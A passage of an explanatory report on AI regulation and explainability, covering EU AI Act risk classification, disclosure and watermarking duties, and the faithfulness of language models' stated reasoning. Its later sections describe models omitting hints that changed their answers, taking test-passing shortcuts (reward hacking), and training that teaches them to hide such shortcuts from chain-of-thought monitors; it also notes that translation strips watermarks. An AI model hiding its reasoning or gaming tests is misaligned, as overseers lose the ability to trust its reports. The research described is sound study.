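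Limits also miss problems they don't measure. An algorithm can lose a little money every day without reaching any threshold, or manipulate prices with orders of normal size. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance for manipulation, but those alerts may not come until the next trading day. Each firm sets limits to suit its own risks, so several firms' algorithms could drive prices down together while each stayed within its limits. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

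A bank cannot switch off fraud screening as safely as a trading firm can withdraw from the market. Without screening, it would have to approve every transaction, including fraudulent ones, or refuse them all. It therefore needs a fallback, such as a short list of simple rules, and staff who have practised switching to it.

Later review also reveals missed frauds more reliably than wrongly blocked payments. If the software lets a fraud through, the cardholder will probably report it. If it blocks an honest payment, the customer may just pay with another card, and the bank never learns of the mistake. The bank could find such mistakes by letting through a small random sample of low-value flagged payments. With the figures above, and if low-value flagged payments are fraudulent as often as other flagged payments, a sample of 1,000 payments of €20 would include about 83 frauds and cost roughly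 €1,650. The other 917 would show which honest customers the software tends to flag, and whether people from some countries or neighbourhoods are among them too often.

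## Forecasting, maintenance and office tools: systems with little at stake

Much of the AI that businesses use makes no decisions about people. It predicts sales, detects that a pump is wearing out or filters junk mail. Critics who call explanations irrelevant have such systems in mind. The EU AI Act requires neither explanation nor human oversight for most of these systems, but they are hard to identify because the same software can be high-risk in one use and not in another.

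### Three ordinary systems

When the supermarket chain from the first section orders too many oranges, it bears the loss itself and finds out within days. Its engineers may study why the forecasting model does badly before holidays, but nobody outside the company needs the result. This kind of forecasting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 50's disclosure duties don't cover the system because it doesn't interact with people or generate content for them. If it uses no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply either. Even in electricity supply, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 leave demand forecasting outside the high-risk class, as long as other systems handle safety.

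Predictive maintenance software uses readings such as vibration and temperature to estimate when a part will fail. A bakery that uses it on a conveyor belt will want to know which bearing to inspect, but it can ask for that when it buys the software. Alerts are harder to check than sales forecasts because once a technician has replaced the bearing, nobody learns whether it would have failed. The bakery can still examine the old part for wear. The Act sets no requirements for this use, though it may if a missed alert could injure someone.

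A spam filter's mistakes can affect outsiders, such as a job applicant whose email lands in the junk folder and who may never learn why nobody replied. But the Act doesn't treat the filter as recruitment software, because its purpose is not to select applicants. The company can easily reduce the risk by having someone check the folder. The GDPR applies because emails contain personal data, although moving a message to a folder will rarely have effects serious enough for Article 22 to apply. If the email program also writes text, some of Article 50's duties may apply.

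Some companies also use software that warns employees before they send a file to the wrong person. Under the draft guidelines, the software is not high-risk if only the employee sees the warning. If her manager sees it too, the tool may count as monitoring workers, which is on the list of high-risk uses.

### How the Act sorts systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Classification by use depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In its draft, the European Commission says that a provider who markets a system for almost any purpose, without consistently excluding the high-risk ones, has a high-risk system. A disclaimer in the terms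 of service is not enough if the sales material promotes high-risk uses.

Article 6(3) exempts a system whose use is on the list if the provider shows that it meets one of four conditions. The examples below follow the draft guidelines.

| Exception | Would probably qualify | Would probably not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the decision |
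| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading for a person to review | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

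The exceptions are meant for software that does not materially influence a decision, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly. A company cannot avoid the requirements by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats linked parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability, finances or other personal aspects. For example, software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might qualify as pattern detection, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who made them. This rule covers only systems whose uses are on the list, so an online shop can profile customers to recommend shoes without its system becoming high-risk.

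The product route to the high-risk class has two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on machinery, lifts or medical devices, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards, but the European Commission says in its draft that the AI is still high-risk if they do so.

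The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The Commission's draft guidelines apply this definition to household gas appliances. Software that optimises combustion to save energy is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules heating is not, because its failure would cause a cold room or a higher bill. The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the definition in July 2026, two months after the Commission published the draft, so the final guidelines may treat borderline cases differently.

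Predictive maintenance is a borderline case. In the draft, detecting worn parts is a safety function if skipping the repair could lead to injury. But the Commission gives a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as an example of a system that is not high-risk, because separate safety systems keep working without it. The two positions are compatible if the test is whether something else would prevent the accident when the software misses a fault. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class also covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

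A maintenance system that falls into the high-risk class will have to meet the Act's duties on information and human oversight. As with medical imaging, Article 86's right to an explanation won't normally apply. That seems reasonable, since the people at risk need a safe machine and have no decision to contest.

### When a scheduling tool starts to rank workers

Suppose the supermarket uses its customer forecast to plan shifts. The forecast shows that a store needs five cashiers on Saturday evening, and eight are free. The software could rotate the shift among all eight or give it to the five with the best punctuality records. Both options use the same forecast and may differ by only a few lines of code, but their legal positions are very different.

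| What the tool does | Likely class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Predicts how many cashiers a store needs | Not high-risk |
| Assigns shifts by workers' stated availability and required permits | Generally not high-risk |
| Makes significant changes to someone's regular hours | Probably high-risk, because working time is a basic term of employment |
| Ranks workers by punctuality, refused shifts and customer ratings, and gives the best shifts to the highest ranked | High-risk, with no exception available |
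| Shows each worker her own sales against the company average, and tells nobody else | Not high-risk |

*Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk. The Commission's draft is narrower. Under it, tools that rely only on neutral facts, such as availability or a forklift permit, may not be high-risk.

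The stricter treatment of rankings makes sense. A cashier who earns €15 an hour loses €120 a week if her rank means one fewer eight-hour shift. If the software recorded her as late on days when the time clock was broken, she has as much reason as a rejected borrower to ask what happened. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the supermarket will have to tell workers about the system before using it and assign someone competent to oversee it. If the effect on her is serious enough, she can also ask for an explanation.

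The supermarket might also have to take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a business becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The supermarket would do this if it bought a neutral scheduler and added the ranking itself. A store manager who thinks she is adjusting a setting could therefore make her employer responsible for the system's design and documentation.

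### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tested this estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It took 106 systems for ordinary company departments from its own public library of AI systems and classified them using a method it had developed with partner companies. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, and thought one system might be prohibited.

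If all the unclear cases had been high-risk, the high-risk share would have reached 58%, but appliedAI expected officials to put most of them in the lower class. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. None of the nine production systems was clearly high-risk, but five were unclear. According to appliedAI, predictive maintenance caused some of the confusion because the software is often not part of the machine it monitors. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they rest on 2021 and 2022 drafts of the Act, whose rules differed significantly from the final ones.

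A later and larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, covered 628 German AI start-ups. The Bavarian digital ministry funded it as part of a programme to help businesses comply with the Act. The researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product materials, classified them with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They classified each start-up by its riskiest use.

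| Class | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Disclosure duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | – |

The institute concluded that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's estimate. But it counted companies, while the Commission had estimated the share of applications. The start-ups had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to put a company in the high-risk group. If each of the 142 companies in that group had only one such use, about 6% of all 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be closer to a quarter. The published totals don't show which figure is more accurate.

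The researchers also did not consider the Article 6(3) exceptions, which probably makes the high-risk share too high. Start-ups that sell AI are also a poor guide to the AI that businesses use, much of which consists of forecasts and filters built in-house or bought from large suppliers. The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) expects most businesses to have some high-risk exposure, particularly in HR, finance and decisions about customers. That may well be true even if few of their systems are high-risk, because a company with 50 AI tools is exposed if just one of them is high-risk.

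### Whether companies can classify their own systems

Providers classify their own systems, and authorities can check the result later. In *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), who all worked at Siemens, studied how 78 employees of a large international company classified systems with an online questionnaire. They watched 11 employees classify real systems. The other 67 used the questionnaire on their own, with definitions and examples.

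Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about products. To answer it, people must know whether any of about 20 EU laws both covers the system and requires an outside assessment. In the observed sessions, people also struggled with "safety component", a term that the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define differently, so an engineer who knows machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing.

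The study measured how difficult people found the task and how confident they felt, so it doesn't show how often they were right. Some who reported no difficulty may have been confidently wrong. The data also predate the draft guidelines, which contain many of the explanations and examples that participants found most useful.

### What businesses want from the guidelines

The Commission consulted on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

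The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), which represents companies of all sizes, sent its objections in July 2026. It says the draft does not make clear when predictive maintenance becomes a safety function rather than an efficiency measure, and that "material influence" on a decision is too vague. It also thinks the passage on broad marketing blurs the line between a system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines separately. These complaints are fair, because companies need to know where these boundaries lie when they design their products.

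DIHK also wants the Commission to confirm that customer support chatbots, route planners for field staff and tools that draft emails are not normally high-risk. That would take the Commission little effort and could reassure many small firms. DIHK's request to limit penalties to deliberate misrepresentation is riskier, because a provider could then avoid penalties by not looking closely at what its system does.

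The main disagreement is over human involvement. DIHK argues that software that supports a human decision, under meaningful oversight, should generally not be classed as high-risk. The European Commission had already rejected this view in its draft, arguing that a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose and that the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The hiring experiments support the Commission, since people often followed biased software they were free to overrule. An exemption for human review would also encourage nominal review, as the word "solely" does in the GDPR.

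### Whether risk tiers answer the irrelevance objection

The AI Act sets duties by risk tier, and it doesn't require explanations of systems like the orange forecast, the bakery's conveyor belt and the spam filter. Their owners have to check that the systems fall outside the high-risk class, but for a sales forecast that should take a few minutes.

In the harder cases, the Act does replace the objection with the problem of how to classify a system, though the classification is not always pointless. The scheduling tool changes class when its assessment of someone starts to affect her income, which is also when she begins to need reasons. The product rules are harder to defend on this ground, because classification can depend on a technical reading of machinery or lift law that has little to do with whether anyone needs an explanation. The final guidelines could help by stating that maintenance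 software is not a safety component if an independent system would prevent the accident anyway.

Companies also have an interest in how they classify their AI systems. In 2023 appliedAI expected them to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but in New York most of the employers that answered researchers had decided that the hiring law did not cover them. A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exception has to register its system, so authorities can find it, but a provider that decides its scheduling tool was never on the high-risk list does not register it. To find providers that got this wrong, an authority would have to buy or borrow some of the scheduling tools on the market and check whether they rank workers.

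## Chatbots and generated media: telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover the supermarket's orange forecast, but it does cover an AI chatbot on the supermarket's website, even one that only suggests recipes. The article requires only a statement that AI is involved, which is easy in a chat window but very hard for a short text that people can copy, edit and translate.

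| What triggers the duty | Who owes it | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that interacts with people | Provider | Tell them they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Generated or altered text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark it so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or no substantial change |
| Software that infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | Lawful use against crime |
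| Deepfakes | Deployer | Label them visibly or audibly | A lighter label for evident art, fiction or satire |
| Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Label it | Human review, with someone editorially responsible |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, but postponed none of the other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty.

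### When a chatbot has to identify itself

The provider must build the notice into the system. One prominent sentence before the first exchange is usually enough, according to the European Commission, and a telephone bot has to say it aloud. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the bot an "assistant". Bots that give financial or health advice, or act as companions, will probably need to repeat the notice from time to time. Any bot must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. An AI agent that emails a hotel should say that it is an AI and who it is acting for.

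The exception for obvious cases is narrow, since the Commission wants almost no doubt to remain that AI is involved. It covers a coding tool available only to professional developers, but not a customer helpdesk bot or a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal.

No notice is needed if an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself. The guidelines add that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. But a company could have its staff press "send" on whatever the software wrote, and customers would have no way of knowing.

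### Labels on deepfakes and published text

People must be able to notice a deepfake label without special software. The guidelines define deepfakes broadly, to include realistic pictures of people who don't exist and AI-generated product photos that make the goods look better than they are. A cheese advertisement with talking mice needs no label, because nobody would think it was real.

Private individuals are exempt from the labelling duty when they use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post the deepfake on social media. The duty therefore does not cover much of the deception people worry about, although the company that provides the software must still mark the file.

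Text needs a label only if a business publishes it to inform the public about something like politics, health or finance. This includes a listed company's reports to investors, but generally not its product descriptions. The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a quick approval or a spell-check does not qualify.

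The guidelines thus rule out nominal review, but readers can't tell whether a review was genuine. An article without a label may have been written entirely by a person, generated by AI and properly checked, or generated by AI and published illegally without a proper check. New York's hiring law created the same uncertainty about employers that posted no audit.

### Metadata and watermarks

The two main kinds of software-readable mark are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is attached to a file and records which tool made it, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Some camera manufacturers also use it for real photographs. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound that people don't notice.

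OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both watermarks and metadata for images. A watermark often survives a screenshot but carries little information beyond where the image came from. Metadata can carry more, but a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, takes the same approach. Its signatories agree to use signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, to preserve marks already in the material people give their systems, and to offer a free way to detect their own marks. Companies that don't sign may comply in other ways, but the European Commission says they will have to show that their methods are adequate.

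Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. No existing technology meets all four criteria, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try one company's tool after another.

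### How a text watermark is detected

A watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to alter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of weather that is cold and either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit it.

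An earlier method, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), works somewhat differently and makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Before each token, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green. A human writer doesn't know the lists and will pick green about half the time. If a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the detector calculates

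*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4).

This measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. Suppose the model picks green 64% of the time:

| Text | Green by chance | Green found | *z* | Chance that human text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, unedited | 25 | 32 | 2.0 | About 1 in 30 |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 100 | 128 | 4.0 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 200 tokens, half rewritten | 100 | 114 | 2.0 | About 1 in 35 |
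| 800 tokens, half rewritten | 400 | 456 | 4.0 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Rewriting half the text weakens the evidence as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. Real edits can weaken it more, because changing one word also changes the lists for the words after it.

A 50-token product review is therefore almost impossible to judge. A shopping site that flagged every review with a *z* of 2 or more would wrongly flag about 300,000 of 10 million short human-written reviews. With a stricter threshold, it would miss most of the generated ones. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that a watermark harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set the length threshold at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many emails, reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

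The strength of a text watermark depends on how many word choices are available, as well as on the text's length. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", there is only one correct next word, so that word cannot be varied to carry the watermark. Factual text and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than an essay of the same length. Lawmakers could change the deadline or the fine, but that would not increase the number of word choices in a 30-word text.

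### What survives editing, compression and translation

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. That test predates Article 50, but the article does not require platforms that merely distribute other people's content to keep the marks, and the Commission only encourages them to do so.

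Image watermarks do better in everyday use, though OpenAI says that compression, cropping, noise and format conversion can degrade them. Deliberate attacks are more effective at removing them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) removed watermarks without access to the detector, after which even the most resistant method tested was detectable in only 43% of images.

Text watermarks can withstand moderate editing if the text is long. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked passages. The detector still found the watermark, but needed about 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests also show editing can weaken its text watermark.

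Translation damages watermarks more because it replaces every word. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024), He, Zhou and colleagues had models write in one language and translated the results into another, after which detecting the watermark was little better than guessing. Someone who wants to hide the use of AI therefore needs only a translation tool that adds no mark of its own.

### What a detected mark proves

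Long texts rarely match a watermark by chance, so most misleading results will come from people misreading correct detections. A watermark shows that an AI system processed the text, but a person may have written it. If a lawyer writes a contract in Polish and has Claude, Anthropic's model, translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries the watermark. The Commission's guidelines treat translation as an edit that needs no marking, so the translated contract would test positive even though the law does not require it to be marked.

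Anthropic warns that human text proofread by AI may trigger a detection, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The risk should be lower with proofreading because nearly all the words remain the author's, but an employer or a university should not treat a detection as proof of cheating.

Tools that rely on writing style can be far less accurate than those that check for a watermark. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven style-based tools in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, the tools classified 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer tools may be better, but a watermark's error rate doesn't depend on how simply someone writes.

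### The first months of compliance

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including many released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

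OpenAI has been more selective. It began watermarking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU in October, but businesses that build on its models must switch the watermark on themselves (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). A company that sells a writing tool under its own name is itself a provider, so if it leaves the watermark off and has no other way to mark its text, it will probably break the law without noticing. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

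Detection has developed more slowly than marking. The Commission says that anyone who may be exposed to the content should be able to check it. Yet Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, which the company considers consistent with the code. OpenAI is also starting with researchers. If detectors were public, a cheat could keep editing until the detector found nothing, but marks do little for ordinary readers who cannot check them.

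Enforcement has barely started. Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Technical standards for marking were still being prepared when the last grace period ended on 2 December. Authorities could begin with the chatbot notice, because an inspector can check for it within a minute by opening a company's chat window.

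### What disclosure costs a business

A notice costs little to display but can reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from employees or from a bot. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the same bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

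This result shows that people care whether they are talking to a machine, which is a good reason to tell them. The study measured sales, not whether customers needed the product, so it doesn't show whether knowing helped them make better decisions. The effect was weaker for customers with experience of AI, so it may well be smaller today.

People who admit to using AI also lose others' trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people such as managers, professors and designers. In each, participants trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who said nothing about it. For example, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less. The drop was similar whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however the person worded it. But trust fell even further when someone else revealed the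 use of AI.

A company that only cares about its reputation will therefore weigh the certain cost of disclosure, *D*, against the larger cost of exposure, *E*. If the probability of exposure is *p*, hiding the AI pays when

*p* × *E* < *D*.

If disclosing its use of AI would lose a company 10 customers and being caught hiding it would lose 25, the company loses fewer customers on average by staying silent as long as the risk of being caught is below 40%. Honest companies then lose business to dishonest ones. A legal duty to disclose can correct this, but only if detection and fines make hiding AI use worse for the company than disclosing it. Detection is weakest for short text, so the law will have to rely more on whistleblowers and company records there.

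### Whether labels help people judge content

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only said the content was AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post.

A label that makes people believe a claim less is useful only if the claim is false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, so a label describing what the AI did might do less harm to accurate content.

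Labels may do even less against a persuasive argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although over nine in ten believed the label. A label is more useful on a fake photograph of an explosion, because viewers have to decide whether the explosion happened, whereas these readers could judge the arguments for themselves.

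Labelling some content may also make the rest look more credible. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with warnings on false news stories. Without any warnings, participants considered sharing 29.8% of the false stories. When some carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those stories but rose to 36.2% for false stories without a warning. These warnings were about accuracy, so AI labels could have a smaller effect. But the danger is plausible because propagandists won't label their work and can run a model on their own computers with the watermark switched off.

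The same experiment suggests a remedy, because the false stories without a warning lost their advantage when the researchers also marked some true stories as verified. News photographers could do something similar by using cameras that digitally sign each picture, so that readers learn to look for proof that a photograph is real.

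## Language models: whether their own explanations can be trusted

A label can show a customer that AI wrote a reply, but not why she was turned down. A company can ask a language model for its reasons, which it can't do with a credit-scoring model. The answer will almost always be fluent, but it may not be true.

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop uses a language model to draft decisions on complaints. A customer's blender broke after 40 days, and the model recommends refusing a refund. The shop could ask the model why and send the customer its answer, which might be that refunds are available only for 30 days. The shop could also read the model's chain of thought, the working many models write out before they answer, which customers usually don't see. Or it could examine the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word.

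Each token the model writes depends on all the text so far, so when the shop asks for reasons, the model produces text that fits the complaint, the shop's policy and the refusal it has already written. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons match the calculation behind the refusal. The chain of thought is more promising, because the model writes it before the decision and it can influence the decision. But much of the model's calculation never appears as text.

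### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, but they can test its explanations by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

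In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that biased them towards a particular answer. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, these biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

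Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on newer models given extra training to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is no more trustworthy than a short one.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning mentioned them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

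| What the hint said about the wrong answer | How often the reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints the models mentioned least are the most likely to appear in a complaint file, which may well contain an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion.

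The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young scored the same responses in a second way, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Customers can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness score that a supplier advertises.

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to choose an answer, not to explain it, so many final answers would probably leave the hint out anyway. Either way, a business that keeps only the final answer loses the chain of thought, which is more informative.

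### Whether the reasons predict other decisions

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps readers predict what the model will decide in similar cases, as a faithful one should.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Each model made a yes-or-no decision and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision in a case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated

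gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has prevented 6 of every 20 mistakes, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question.

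Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had reached the same decision. The gain fell by only two to four percentage points. They see this drop as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But most of the gain came from having a sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency from the first explanation alone. Similarly, a shop could send one customer a convincing letter saying it applies the same policy to everyone, then make an exception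 for the next customer.

A model can also suggest what would have changed its decision, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation that lenders can give. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers warn against relying on such answers without checking them.

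### Newer models and their written reasoning

A chain of thought can mislead in several ways, and no single test detects them all. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend a set of tests:

| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant a hint | The reasoning omits a hint that changed the answer |
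| Writing helps the model calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Shorten or alter the reasoning | The answer doesn't change as the words suggest it should |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning | Performance drops although the meaning is the same |

They found that no leading developer reports results for the full set. The developers' reports on their 2026 models are mixed. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models, and that it can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic's internal tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

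OpenAI's researchers expect the difficulty to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that better basic training and some design changes improve what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, according to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), but the test that revealed it did not exist when the model came out.

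These disclosures are mainly about detecting dangerous behaviour, but they matter for ordinary explanations too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A blender refund is easy enough that the strongest models may decide it before writing anything, in which case the reasoning that follows could do little to explain the decision.

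### How training can hide a shortcut

Developers sometimes find that a model takes shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the model discusses the shortcut in its reasoning, it is tempting to penalise reasoning of that kind. Suppose the shortcut earns the model an extra reward *g*, and mentioning it costs a penalty *p*:

| Behaviour | Extra reward |
|---|---|
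| No shortcut | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | *g* − *p* |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | *g* |

If training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model gets the highest reward by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common, so the penalty discourages shortcuts only if the model can't take them without writing about them.

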